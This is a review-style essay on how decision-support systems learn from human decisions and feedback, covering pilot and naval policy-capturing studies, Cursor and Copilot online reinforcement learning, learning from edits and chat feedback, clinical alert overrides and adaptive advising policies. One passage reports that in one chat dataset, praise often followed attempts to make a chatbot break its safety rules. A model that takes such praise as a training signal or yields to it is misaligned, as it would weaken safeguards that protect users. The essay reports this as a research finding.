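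Two conference papers, probably about the same experiment, compared linear models with decision trees as predictors of how participants sorted contacts in a simulated naval air-defence task. *Capturing Non-linear Judgment Policies Using Decision Tree Models of Classification Behavior* (Vallières, Lafond and colleagues, 2015) reports that trees predicted each person's decisions better than linear regression did, including on held-out cases, and that the trees classified the contacts more accurately than the people they were fitted to. *Linear Versus Non-Linear Policy Capturing in a Dynamic Classification Task* (Lafond, Roberge-Valliere and colleagues, 2015) reports that people with more complex trees had different response times. This hints that the trees reflect something about how people decide, but a correlation cannot establish that people reason by the same rules.

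The timing of the system's advice also matters. In *Comparing Two Decision Support Modes Using the Cognitive Shadow Online Policy-Capturing System*, Lafond, Labonté and colleagues (2020) had participants judge the threat from simulated aircraft. One group saw the system's recommendation before deciding, another decided first and received a warning if the model disagreed, and a third had no help. The recommendation group did no better than the group without help. The warning group was more accurate, and stayed so when the researchers removed the tool without notice. This group trusted the tool less at first than the recommendation group did, but the difference soon faded. Neither arrangement changed participants' workload.

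The models were also more accurate when people decided before seeing the system's advice. One possible reason is that the system then learned from decisions its advice had not yet influenced. Another is that people who have to decide first think harder about each case and decide more consistently.

#### Pilots and landings

Several studies applied the system to unstable approaches, in which an aircraft nears the runway with its speed or path well off target. The pilot must either land or go around (break off the landing and try again). In *Pilots' decision-making during unstabilized approaches*, Salvan, Marois and colleagues had four experienced pilots decide 50 cases each from an instrument display and fitted one group model to all 200 decisions. The model matched the pilots' majority decision in 29 of 30 further cases.

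However, the majority chose to land in 27 of those 30 cases, so a program that always answered "land" would have scored 90%. The model found two of the three go-arounds. After the system's warnings, pilots agreed with the majority 3.1 percentage points more often on average. Salvan and colleagues report that this gain was statistically significant and that all four pilots improved, but even if the warnings had no effect, all four would improve by chance one time in 16.

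Agreement with a majority of pilots is also a doubtful measure of safety. Salvan and colleagues cite a study in which half of the pilots wrongly persisted with a landing. If the four pilots share that tendency, the model will learn it from their majority decisions. The researchers had tried to balance the cases between the two decisions, using a rule drawn from interviews with expert pilots, but the participants landed far more often than the rule implied. This is a reason to learn from decisions as well as interviews, because experts may not do what they say they would. But it doesn't show whether the rule or the decisions were safer.

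Ramon Alaman, Marois and colleagues moved the task to a flight simulator in *Integration of Policy Capturing for Online Support of Pilot Decisions*. Again there were four pilots, averaging 18.8 years' experience, so they were probably the same people. The researchers had data from 63 decisions. Logistic regression predicted 67.3% of them, a decision tree 95.8%, and a support vector classifier, which can draw a curved boundary between the two possible decisions, 99.8%.

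The last two figures are probably too high. The researchers used the held-out decisions to tune the models and had no separate test set, and they warn that the models may be overfitted, meaning they may have learned chance patterns in the data. The approaches also came from only 24 scenarios, and a pilot who continued at 1,000 feet decided again at 500 feet, so many held-out decisions would have closely resembled those used for training. The study does show that software can collect decisions from a realistic simulator and fit models to them.

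#### Asking what would have changed the decision

An ordinary decision reveals only which side of the operator's boundary a case falls on. Suppose a nurse escalates a patient who is taking 24 breaths a minute. If she adds that she would only have observed the same patient at 22, the developers know her boundary lies between 22 and 24. If she says 12 instead, they learn very little.

Ramon Alaman, Lafond and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Counterfactual for AI-Assisted Decision Support*, tested questions of this kind on 44 students and university employees, none of them recruited as pilots. In each case, participants saw a storm ahead of an aircraft and either stayed on course or chose one of three diversions, weighing fuel against distance from the storm as they saw fit. After 130 ordinary cases, they decided 20 more, and for each one they also named their second choice and changed one feature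 of the case so that they would now prefer that second choice. The system learned only from ordinary decisions for half of the participants, while for the other half the 20 altered cases replaced 20 ordinary ones.

The new method did not raise agreement between model and participant overall. On 20 test cases, the models predicted 71.8% of first decisions in the ordinary group and 58.9% in the group with altered cases. Differences between the participants in the two groups may explain some of this gap, so the researchers also fitted both kinds of model to every participant's data. The ordinary models then scored 67.5% and the altered-case models 63.6%, a difference that could plausibly be chance (p = 0.060).

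The altered cases helped more when participants had made small changes, which fits the example of the nurse's breathing threshold, but most participants made large ones. The advantage of small changes was found in a search for explanations after the main result, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment. For example, the software could propose a small change that the participant would only confirm or reject. Ramon Alaman and colleagues plan work of this kind.

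The participants also responded strongly to the advice. In the ordinary group, agreement with the model rose from 72% before participants saw its recommendations to 86% afterwards, which means they changed about half of the decisions that differed from the model's. The task had no correct answers because participants set their own priorities, so nobody can tell whether the changes were improvements.

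#### A task with known answers

In a more recent task, each decision does have a correct answer. In *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026) asked 35 people to classify ships by counting suspicious features. A ship with up to two of the seven features was friendly, one with three or four was uncertain, and one with five or more was suspect. The researchers have so far collected only decisions made without the Cognitive Shadow, which they plan to add later.

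Participants correctly identified 96% to 98% of friendly ships, depending on the scenario, but only 60% to 75% of suspect ones. When they were wrong, they usually chose the less threatening class. A model trained on these decisions would probably reproduce this bias because the errors are systematic. In this case, the developers could avoid the problem by training on the correct answers instead.

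### Learning from the options not taken

So far, each case has involved a single patient, aircraft or ship. A nurse also has to decide whom to see first when several patients are waiting, and the patients and their number change every time. *Co-adaptive Human Machine Teaming with a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Jensen, 2019), a set of slides from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, describes apprenticeship scheduling, a method that Matthew Gombolay and colleagues developed for such choices. The method compares the action a person took with each alternative she had at that moment.

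Suppose three patients are waiting. Patient A has a warning score of 3 and last saw a nurse 60 minutes ago, B has a score of 5 and has waited 20 minutes, and C has a score of 2 and has waited 30 minutes. The nurse goes to B. The software subtracts A's features from B's to get (2, −40), and C's from B's to get (3, −10), and labels both differences "chosen". It then reverses the signs to get (−2, 40) and (−3, 10), which it labels "not chosen". One decision among n options therefore gives 2(n − 1) training examples, but they are not independent evidence because they all come from the same choice.

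From many such examples, the software learns a decision tree f that estimates the probability that the nurse would choose the first patient of a pair over the second. For a new set of patients, it predicts the patient i with the highest total

Σ_j f(x_i − x_j),

where x_i and x_j are the features of two patients and the sum runs over all the others. Say the tree gives 0.8 if the first patient's score is at least 2 higher, 0.2 if it is at least 2 lower, and otherwise 0.6 if the first patient has waited longer and 0.4 if not.

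| New patient | Warning score | Minutes waited | Comparisons with the other two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 4 | 10 | 0.4 + 0.8 | 1.2 |
| E | 4 | 50 | 0.6 + 0.8 | 1.4 |
| F | 1 | 90 | 0.2 + 0.2 | 0.4 |

The software predicts that the nurse will go to E. It needs a record of who was waiting as well as whom she chose, which is easier to get in a simulator than on a ward. The method also copies poor priorities as readily as good ones. Jensen describes one remedy, COVAS, which uses the learned schedule only as a starting point for an optimisation program. That program can improve on the person's schedule because it measures schedules against a stated objective. According to Jensen, COVAS solved larger problems about ten times faster than optimisation alone.

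Jensen's group also tested whether software makes a better partner when it learns from the player's own decisions. In a rescue game, the player directed rescue workers while a drone acted as a decoy. Participants first practised, then played while the software recorded their decisions. The researchers then trained the drone's software offline, and the participants played again with the drone as a partner. They were not told how it had been trained.

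In preliminary results from about 25 participants, players reported a lower workload and used fewer resources with drones that replayed earlier play, either unchanged or with random variation, than with a drone labelled "idle". Jensen gives p-values of 0.042 and 0.057 for these comparisons and notes that the study needed more data. If the idle drone did nothing, as the label suggests, players may have benefited from having any help at all. Jensen reports no results for the condition with an apprentice model, which he marks as not yet run. He lists over 40 participants and tests of all four conditions among his next steps, with the analysis still to be completed.

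### From the simulator to live work

Simulator training usually includes far more emergencies than ordinary work does, because staff need to practise them. Salvan and colleagues cite a finding that only about 3% of real unstable approaches end in a go-around. The share was 10% in their own test cases, and half of the scenarios in the flight-simulator study were chosen to prompt a go-around.

Simulating equal numbers of patients who do and don't deteriorate helps with fitting, since a model needs examples of both decisions, but it makes test results misleading. Suppose that an adviser recommends escalation for 90% of the patients who will deteriorate and for 10% of the others. If half of 1,000 simulated patients deteriorate, it recommends 450 needed escalations and 50 needless ones, so 90% of its recommendations to escalate are right. If only 5% of 1,000 real patients deteriorate, it recommends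 45 needed escalations and 95 needless ones, so only 32% are right. These escalations may still be worthwhile, given the harm of missing a deterioration, but nurses who practised with the adviser on simulated patients will find it much less reliable than they expected.

The stakes also differ. A nurse may escalate more freely in an exercise than she would at night on the ward, because a simulated call doesn't wake a doctor. A model fitted to her exercise decisions would then escalate too often on the ward. It could instead escalate too rarely if trainees hold back to look confident in front of an instructor.

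An important advantage of training is that developers can know the right answers. They can train the adviser mainly on the most accurate operators' decisions, or fit it to the answers themselves. Armstrong describes a study in which 15 psychiatrists predicted which of 40 patients would become violent. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.49 with a patient's suspiciousness, but actual assaults had a correlation of −0.03 with it. Fitting a model to the assaults instead of the psychiatrists' predictions would have avoided this mistake. In a simulator, though, someone has to write the answers. If the people who write a hospital's exercises share a mistaken belief about confused patients, the adviser will learn it too.

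Testing an adviser on held-out simulated cases cannot reveal any of these problems. Hardy and colleagues distinguish out-of-sample prediction, which covers new cases of the same kind, from out-of-population prediction, which covers cases from a different setting. An adviser that moves from the simulator to the ward needs out-of-population prediction, but a good score on held-out exercises is evidence only of out-of-sample prediction.

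When a model's training fails to transfer, the first sign is that it agrees less often with decisions nurses make without seeing its advice. Suppose a model agreed with nurses on 90% of held-out simulated cases but on only 156 of 200 live ones, or 78%. With 200 cases, chance would rarely move the figure by more than about 4 points. The developers should then check whether the disagreements are concentrated in particular kinds of patient. They might find 89% agreement (134 of 150) for kinds that appeared in the simulator, but 44% (22 of 50) for patients on strong painkillers after surgery, which the exercises left out.

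The psychologist Paul Meehl called such missing facts "broken leg cues". Someone who sees that a racehorse has a broken leg knows not to bet on it, but a model without a feature for the horse's health will base its prediction on the horse's past form. Armstrong wrote in 2001 that no researcher had found this to be a serious problem for bootstrapping, although the studies he reviewed mostly tested models on the same kinds of cases used to fit them.

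Overall agreement can also stay high while an adviser fails. If nurses observe 95% of real patients, a model that never recommends escalation agrees with them 95% of the time. The developers should therefore check agreement separately for patients the nurses escalate and patients they observe. Even then, the developers cannot tell from the decisions alone who was right, so they would need to see what happened to the 50 patients on painkillers before adding the nurses' decisions to the training data.

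## Learning from acceptances, rejections and edits in live use

Once the adviser is in use, the operator's decisions become responses to its advice, and nearly all of these responses can be interpreted in more than one way.

### What each response shows

| Response | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | The operator took the advice | Whether she agreed, did not check, or would have done the same anyway |
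| Rejection | She did something else | Whether the advice was wrong, badly timed or impossible to carry out |
| Edit | What she changed, and to what | Whether she corrected an error or followed her own taste, and whether she read the rest |
| Delay | How long she took to decide | Whether she was thinking about the advice or seeing to another patient |
| No response | No decision followed | Whether she saw the advice at all |
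| Later reversal | She changed her decision | Whether she found a mistake or the patient's condition changed |

Software often records these responses as if they were the same. GitHub Copilot, an assistant that proposes code as people type, counts a suggestion as rejected when the programmer keeps typing. The log then looks the same whether she read the suggestion and disliked it or never looked at it. If she accepts ten lines and deletes eight of them a minute later, the log still shows an acceptance unless the software checks the code again.

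Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion*, tested how much a programmer's situation affects whether they accept a suggestion. They asked 21 Copilot users to go back over 1,096 suggestions and label what they had been doing at the time. A model without these labels predicted 61.9% of their decisions correctly, and one with them predicted 83.6%. The labels may have inflated the second figure, because the programmers already knew what they had decided when they wrote them. Even so, acceptance seems to depend heavily on things that ordinary logs leave out.

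### A minimal log record

Developers cannot recover most of this information afterwards, so they have to decide in advance what to store. A minimal record for the invented ward might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Case | Vital signs and notes as they stood at 02:10 |
| Advice | Escalate (estimated risk 15%) |
| Model version | Version 14, which had a 90% chance of giving this advice |
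| Whether the nurse saw the advice | Yes, at 02:14 |
| First decision | Observe, entered before she saw the advice |
| Final decision | Escalate |
| Time taken | 2 minutes after seeing the advice |
| Outcome | Moved to intensive care at 05:40 |

The software should store the case as it stood when the nurse decided, since a later blood test could make her decision look careless. It should add later changes as new entries without overwriting old ones, so that reversals stay visible. It can record the nurse's first decision only if she has to decide before seeing the advice. That record separates the patients she would have escalated anyway from those for whom the advice changed her mind. The probability of giving a particular piece of advice matters only if the adviser sometimes varies its advice at random, as some training methods require.

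### Cursor Tab

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI. Its Tab feature predicts the programmer's next change and shows it as a suggestion, which she can accept by pressing the Tab key. In the company blog post *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jain (2025) and two colleagues explain how Cursor trains the model behind Tab on whether programmers accept its suggestions. The training uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher numerical reward. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor can collect far more decisions than a hospital could.

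The post illustrates the method with a simple reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns an average of

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore gains by showing a suggestion when p is above 25% and staying silent when p is below it. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. For any other threshold t, the developers would use a reward of 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one. Cursor's real reward is more complicated because it also depends on the suggestion's size and the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the code to make more suggestions.

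The 25% threshold is the chance that the programmer accepts the suggestion, whereas the ward's 10% was a patient's risk of harm.

#### The policy gradient

Cursor trains the model with a policy gradient method. The model varies its behaviour at random, and training makes the actions that earned a high reward more likely and those that earned a low one less likely. Let π(a | s, θ) be the probability that a model with parameters θ takes action a in situation s, and let R(s, a) be the reward. The average reward J then changes with the parameters according to

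∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)],

where ∇ gives the direction in which a small change in θ raises a quantity fastest. Developers can estimate the right-hand side by averaging over logged suggestions, without first building a model of how programmers decide.

A toy model with one parameter, θ, shows its suggestion with probability q = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ)). θ starts at 0, so q is 50%. When the model shows a suggestion, the gradient of log q is 1 − q, or 0.5. With a step size of 1, an acceptance adds 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 to θ, which raises q to 59%. A rejection subtracts 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, which lowers q to 47%. If programmers accept one suggestion in four, the increase from one acceptance cancels the decreases from three rejections, which matches the 25% threshold.

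#### Why the data must be on-policy

The formula averages over the actions of the model that the developers are updating. Data from that version is called on-policy. After an update, the existing logs record the previous version's actions.

Suppose the old model showed suggestion A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and programmers accept A in 20% of cases and B in 60%. The average rewards are −0.05 for A and 0.35 for B, so the old logs average −0.01. An updated model that shows each half the time would average 0.15. Developers could estimate this average from the old logs by counting each A record 0.56 times and each B record five times, the ratios of the new probabilities to the old ones. The log record includes the chance of giving the advice so that developers can calculate these ratios. But the estimate relies on a small number of B records, and no weighting can estimate the reward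 for a suggestion that the old model never made.

Cursor avoids the problem by releasing each new version to users and collecting fresh data for the next step, a cycle that took 1.5 to 2 hours in September 2025. A ward that makes 100 decisions a day would collect about eight in that time, and most of their outcomes would still be unknown.

#### What the results measure

Cursor reports that its new Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and has a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw fewer that they did not want. Cursor later extended live training to its coding agent, Composer.

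GitHub has published similar figures for Copilot's next edit suggestions, which propose changes to existing code. Its developers first trained on pull requests, which are finished changes submitted for review. The model was too cautious. The data lacked the intermediate steps of editing and contained almost no cases where the right action was to do nothing. The developers then recorded volunteers' editing sessions and trained on those. In later reinforcement learning, a large language model provided the reward by grading suggestions against written criteria. GitHub uses acceptance to compare a new model with the current one on a small share of live requests.

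| Update | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot, April release | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May release | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot, November release | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

In three of the four updates, the acceptance rate rose by about a quarter while programmers accepted roughly the same number of suggestions or slightly fewer. Fewer interruptions are a benefit, but neither of Cursor's figures measures code quality. A suggestion that contains a bug still raises the acceptance rate if a programmer accepts it.

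### Hiding weak suggestions with a separate model

Developers can also leave the adviser unchanged and train a second model to predict whether the user will accept a suggestion, then hide any suggestion that scores too low. Jain reports that a programmer who examined Copilot in 2022 found a filter that computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%.

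Mozannar and colleagues worked out where such a threshold should lie if the aim is to save the programmer time. Let V be the time she needs to check a suggestion, L the time she waits for it, W the time to write the code herself and E the time to edit a suggestion she has accepted. With a suggestion, she spends V + L + pE + (1 − p)W on average. Without one, she spends W. The suggestion therefore saves time only if

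p > (V + L) / (W − E).

If checking takes 3 seconds, waiting 1, writing 20 and editing 4, the threshold is (3 + 1)/(20 − 4), or 25%. If writing took 60 seconds and the other times stayed the same, the threshold would fall to 7%, so the best threshold varies from one suggestion to the next. The researchers could not estimate these times well (their best model explained only 13% of the variation in checking time), so they predicted acceptance instead.

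The researchers used two weeks of logs from 535 programmers at Microsoft, who had seen about 169,000 suggestions and accepted roughly a fifth. One model uses only the code and the recent session, and can sometimes rule out a suggestion before Copilot generates it. When that model is too uncertain, a second one evaluates the suggestion itself. At a cautious setting, the system would have hidden 25% of the suggestions, 95% of which programmers had rejected. At a bolder setting, it would have hidden 53%, 91% of which they had rejected.

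The bolder setting would hide about a fifth of the suggestions that programmers wanted. Of every 1,000 suggestions in the test data, programmers accepted 225. The filter would hide 529, including about 46 that they had accepted. They had accepted 179 of the remaining 471, so the acceptance rate would rise from 22.5% to 38%. (Mozannar and colleagues give a rate of 45.6% and expect it to be an overestimate. Their formula subtracts only about 10 accepted suggestions per 1,000, when it should subtract 46.) These calculations use past logs, so they cannot show whether programmers would work faster with the filter.

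A second experiment tested what would happen if the acceptance model chose which suggestion to show. The researchers took correct solutions to 164 programming problems, cut each one off at every possible point, and had the model score the fragments and the full solution. When the prompt already included some of the solution's code, the model gave its highest score to a fragment that ended within the first fifth of the solution in over 60 problems. In at least 40, the highest score went to the first token alone, which is a word or part of a word. A short fragment is less likely to contain something the programmer dislikes, but it saves her less work. Cursor's adjustment for the size of a suggestion may counter this bias, although the company does not publish the details.

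Developers can tune the filter on old logs before it affects anyone. Cursor's method requires them to try each version on users, but it can change what the model suggests, while a filter can only remove suggestions.

### Learning from edits

An edit gives developers more information than an acceptance or a rejection. Suppose the adviser on the ward also drafts the message that calls the doctor, and the nurse moves the vital signs to the top and cuts the patient's history to one line. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes PRELUDE, a framework for learning from such changes, and CIPHER, an algorithm that implements it.

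For each new case, CIPHER retrieves the most similar past cases and the written preferences stored with them. If it retrieves several, a language model merges their preferences into one description, such as "vital signs first, one line of history". The model then writes a draft that follows the description, which the user can edit. If the edit is large, the model writes a preference that would explain the changes, and CIPHER stores it with the case. Otherwise, CIPHER stores the description it used. The language model's parameters never change, and the user can read and correct the stored preferences.

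Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on 200 documents for each of two tasks, with GPT-4 playing the user. Each kind of document had its own preferred style, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages. Compared with a system that learned nothing, CIPHER reduced the amount of editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Its output still needed about five times as much editing as that of a system given the true preferences. Two methods that learned one preference for all documents did worse on summaries than the system that learned nothing, which supports storing each preference with the case it came from.

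In a small check, three human participants edited 20 drafts. They made about twice as many changes to CIPHER's drafts as to drafts based on the true preferences. The researchers had told them which preferences to apply, so the check did not test whether CIPHER can learn people's own preferences.

CIPHER also treats an unedited draft as confirmation of the preference it inferred, so a nurse who is too busy to edit would reinforce that inference whether or not it was right. An edit may also correct a factual error rather than reflect a preference about style. If the nurse changes a drug dose in the draft, the developers should find out why the dose was wrong before the adviser stores the change as her preference.

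### Learning from conversations

Chatbot users often say in their next message what was wrong with an answer. Much of the research on these messages uses WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify users' messages. About 27% were further attempts at the same request that included some feedback, and only 1% were praise.

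They then trained a smaller model on these conversations. It rewrote its unsatisfactory answers using the feedback, and training made the rewrites more likely and the originals less likely. Its win rate against ChatGPT, as judged by another language model, rose from 32.5% to 52.0%. However, a version that rewrote the answers without seeing the feedback reached 46.3%, so most of the gain did not depend on what the users had said. Without filtering, the gain on this kind of test was 2.5 percentage points, compared with 23.4 with it. The researchers had also replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from the smaller model, so the users' complaints were not about the text the model was learning to improve.

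Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the follow-up message more directly. Their method compares the probability that the model gives each token of its answer, y_i, with and without knowledge of the user's next message:

A_i = log [π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i)].

In this formula, x is the conversation so far, o is the follow-up, and y_<i is the answer before token i. In the paper's example, a user asks for YES or NO, receives a full sentence, and complains. Given the complaint, the model assigns the extra words a lower probability. If the probability of one of them fell from 60% to 15%, A_i would be log 0.25, or about −1.4, and training would make that word less likely.

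After training on 14,000 conversations, a model with 8 billion parameters improved on every test, though usually by one to three points. A model half its size gained 8.2 points on one test of general helpfulness but lost 1.2 on hard maths and coding questions. Older ChatGPT models had written the answers in the training data, which made it off-policy, and the logs lacked the probabilities needed to correct for this. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore trained on an approximation that they acknowledge is biased.

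Other results are less encouraging. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that in one collection of conversations, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get the chatbot to break its safety rules, and users gave the praise to encourage it. Liu and colleagues also had a stronger model write new answers to requests that had drawn complaints, either with or without seeing the complaint, and trained smaller models on each set. For one small model trained on WildChat, using the complaints raised its score on short test questions from 6.38 to 6.86 out of 10. On longer questions from real users, its score fell from 28.0 to 23.4, below its score before any training.

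Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that user feedback is useful, but that language models acting as judges fail to notice its usefulness. They had models revise answers from real conversations with and without seeing the user's complaint. A larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, and a smaller model in 53% and 26%. When only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem, a language model judge preferred that revision in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

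One weakness in this argument is that a language model also judged which revisions had fixed the problem. On the real conversations, its judgments agreed only weakly with those of human annotators (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The evidence is firmer for answers into which the researchers had inserted errors. Agreement on these was 0.81, but the judge chose the corrected answer in only 55% of the larger model's cases. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested revisions and did not train any models, so they have not shown that models trained on feedback are better than the earlier studies found.

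They also used a model to classify the feedback, and it labelled only 48% as applying to everyone who asked the same question. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan, training on that correction could make the assistant give vegan recipes to people who never asked for them.

### Revising clinical alerts

Hospitals also record why clinicians override alerts, often by having them choose a reason from a list. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examines an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 742 out of 1,243 times (60%). In 650 of those overrides, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Most had therefore either postponed the decision or picked a convenient reason. An adviser that counted all 742 overrides as rejections would learn that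 its advice was usually wrong. In free-text comments, clinicians gave other reasons, including that the patient could not tolerate the drug and that another doctor was responsible.

The systematic review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* found that clinicians were more often right to override alerts about allergies and duplicate drugs than alerts about kidney function or drug interactions. Inappropriate overrides were associated with a higher risk of harm from drugs. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding can become a habit after many false alarms, in which case an override gives almost no information about the patient.

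Hospital staff can use override records to find alerts that need attention, and then work out the cause. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* gives examples of the faults this can uncover. An alert for nurses about suicidal patients was triggered by diagnoses such as depression on the patient's general problem list, when it should have used the reason for admission, and it offered the nurse no action to take. Another alert fired by accident when an outpatient clinician opened a patient's record. Its override rate also depended on the number of patients and how ill they were, so a high rate alone would have been a poor guide to the fault.

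A third alert reminded doctors to check the medicines that new patients had been taking at home, but it fired if the doctors started before the pharmacists had finished their part. An adviser trained on the overrides might learn to stop giving the reminder, when it would be better to delay it until the pharmacists have finished.

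## Learning when and how to advise each operator

An adviser can become more useful without changing its judgement of any case. The hospital can keep the same risk estimate and escalation threshold and let the software learn when to show its advice, in what form, and to which nurse. The filter for Copilot's suggestions similarly controlled when they appeared, but based on the chance that a programmer would accept them. Other researchers have trained such software on whether people end up deciding correctly, which requires data on the right answers or outcomes.

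### Speaking only when it helps

In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) studied predictions of whether defendants released before trial would commit another crime or fail to appear in court. They left unchanged an existing algorithm that estimated each defendant's risk, and trained a second model, the advising policy, to decide whether to show the estimate. They trained it on 6,250 predictions that 250 people had made without help. They labelled a case "advise" if the algorithm's estimate was closer than the person's to what the defendant went on to do, and "do not advise" otherwise. The policy uses the person's own first prediction, so people have to make one before they see any advice.

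The researchers then had 1,096 online workers each predict the risk of 50 defendants. The score in the table is 1 minus the squared error, averaged over predictions.

| When workers saw the algorithm's estimate | Score | Share of advice adopted exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| Always, after a first prediction | 0.770 | 31% |
| At random, about a third of the time | 0.755 | 68% |
| When the learned policy chose to show it | 0.781 | 74% |
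| Only when it was in fact closer to the outcome | 0.825 | 72% |

The learned policy gave advice in 37% of cases and chose correctly whether to advise in 74%. The last row is an upper limit because it depends on knowing the outcome in advance, which nobody can do. The algorithm alone scored 0.80.

A worker who gave every defendant a 30% risk would have scored 0.78 or 0.79 on this measure, because between 30% and 33% of the defendants in the data broke their release terms. The learned policy therefore brought workers about level with a constant guess. On a second measure, 1 minus the plain error, workers with the learned policy scored 0.62 and the algorithm scored 0.60. Beating the algorithm on this second measure is weak evidence that the workers predicted well, because giving every defendant a risk of zero would have scored at least 0.67.

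The policy also changed which mistakes people made. With a cut-off of 30% for "high risk", workers with the learned policy wrongly classed 23% of the defendants who kept to their terms as high risk, compared with 38% for workers who always saw the advice. However, workers with the learned policy missed 51% of the defendants who broke their terms, compared with 42%. If nurses made errors at the same rates with 100 patients, 30 of whom would deteriorate, the loss at the ward's costs would be about 185 units with the learned policy and about 170 with constant advice. A hospital should therefore train an advising policy on its own costs, because a label that records only which estimate was closer does not reflect how much worse a missed deterioration is than a needless call.

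Advising people less often may make them more likely to follow the advice. In the random group, workers who saw less advice adopted a larger share of it (a correlation of −0.23). Because how often each worker saw advice was random, the frequency probably had some effect, though a small one. Constant advice also changed the workers' own first predictions. They almost stopped predicting a risk of zero, a prediction the algorithm never made, even though people were more accurate when they predicted zero than when they didn't. Workers with the learned policy still predicted zero 11% of the time.

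### Trying out forms of help

Noti and Chen needed a set of earlier predictions, and their policy offers only one form of help. A contextual bandit is an algorithm that can start without data and choose among several forms. It tries an option, observes the result, and favours the options that have worked in similar situations. On the ward, the options might be to show nothing, to show the risk estimate, or to show only the signs it is based on. For each option A, the software keeps an estimate r_A(x) of how often the nurse errs with that option in cases like x. Each case provides data only on the option used, so the software has to try every option occasionally.

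A common solution gives options with little data the benefit of the doubt. One simple rule chooses the option with the lowest value of

r_A(x) − c / √n_A,

where n_A is the number of similar cases in which the software has tried option A, and c sets how much it explores. Suppose c is 0.3, and the nurse has erred in 4 of 20 similar cases with the risk estimate and in 1 of 4 with the signs alone. The values are 0.20 − 0.07 = 0.13 and 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10. The software shows the signs, even though she has done slightly worse with them so far. If she errs again, their value rises to 0.27 and the software returns to the risk estimate.

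Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, built Modiste, a tool that learns this way for each new user. One version estimates errors with a linear model, and the other averages the user's results on the most similar past cases. The researchers compared both versions with every fixed form of help and with a pooled policy, which took a majority vote of the policies learned for ten earlier users.

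In the first experiment, 30 online workers each labelled 100 pictures of animals. They worked alone, with a model's prediction, or with a summary of other people's labels. The researchers had corrupted some kinds of picture so that no form of help was best for every kind. The similar-cases version of Modiste led to fewer errors than every alternative (p < 0.001). In the second experiment, 50 workers each answered 60 questions on four school and university subjects, with or without answers from an early language model. Both versions beat working alone, but neither beat always showing the model's answer, which helped most people.

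The clear result therefore comes from a task built to favour personalisation. It also comes from little data, since each picture group had five people and the researchers compared errors over the last ten decisions. Modiste received the right answer immediately after every decision, whereas an adviser on a ward would often have to wait for the outcome. Bhatt and colleagues leave delayed feedback to future work.

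### Learning from logged interactions

Developers can avoid experimenting on live cases by training the adviser on stored ones. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, first collected data from 142 people who chose between two sets of exercises for fictitious clients. An AI that was right 75% of the time supplied the advice. The software chose largely at random among four options: no help, a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, or a recommendation on request.

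The researchers then used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value Q(s, a) of giving help a in situation s. It goes through the stored decisions and updates each estimate by

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, α is the size of the step and γ is the weight given to the future. If Q is 0.5, α is 0.1 and γ is 0, a correct decision (r = 1) raises Q to 0.55 and a wrong one (r = 0) lowers it to 0.45. The finished policy gives whichever help has the highest Q.

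Buçinca and colleagues trained one policy for accuracy, with a discount factor of γ = 0, which makes the method a bandit trained on stored decisions. They trained another for the person's learning, with γ = 0.99, and rewarded it when the person later answered a question on the same concept correctly without help. Learning matters because people who rely on an adviser may lose skill. With 64 situations and four forms of help, the 3,408 stored decisions averaged only about 13 per combination.

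Two experiments tested the policies, the first with 316 people and the second with 964. The researchers divided participants by their "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking hard. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

| Experiment and need for cognition | Accuracy policy | Learning policy | Recommendation and explanation every time | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
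| First, high | 75% | 66% | 67% | 71% |
| First, low | 70% | 68% | 65% | 71% |
| Second, high | 75% | 67% | 69% | 73% |
| Second, low | 77% | 68% | 67% | 73% |

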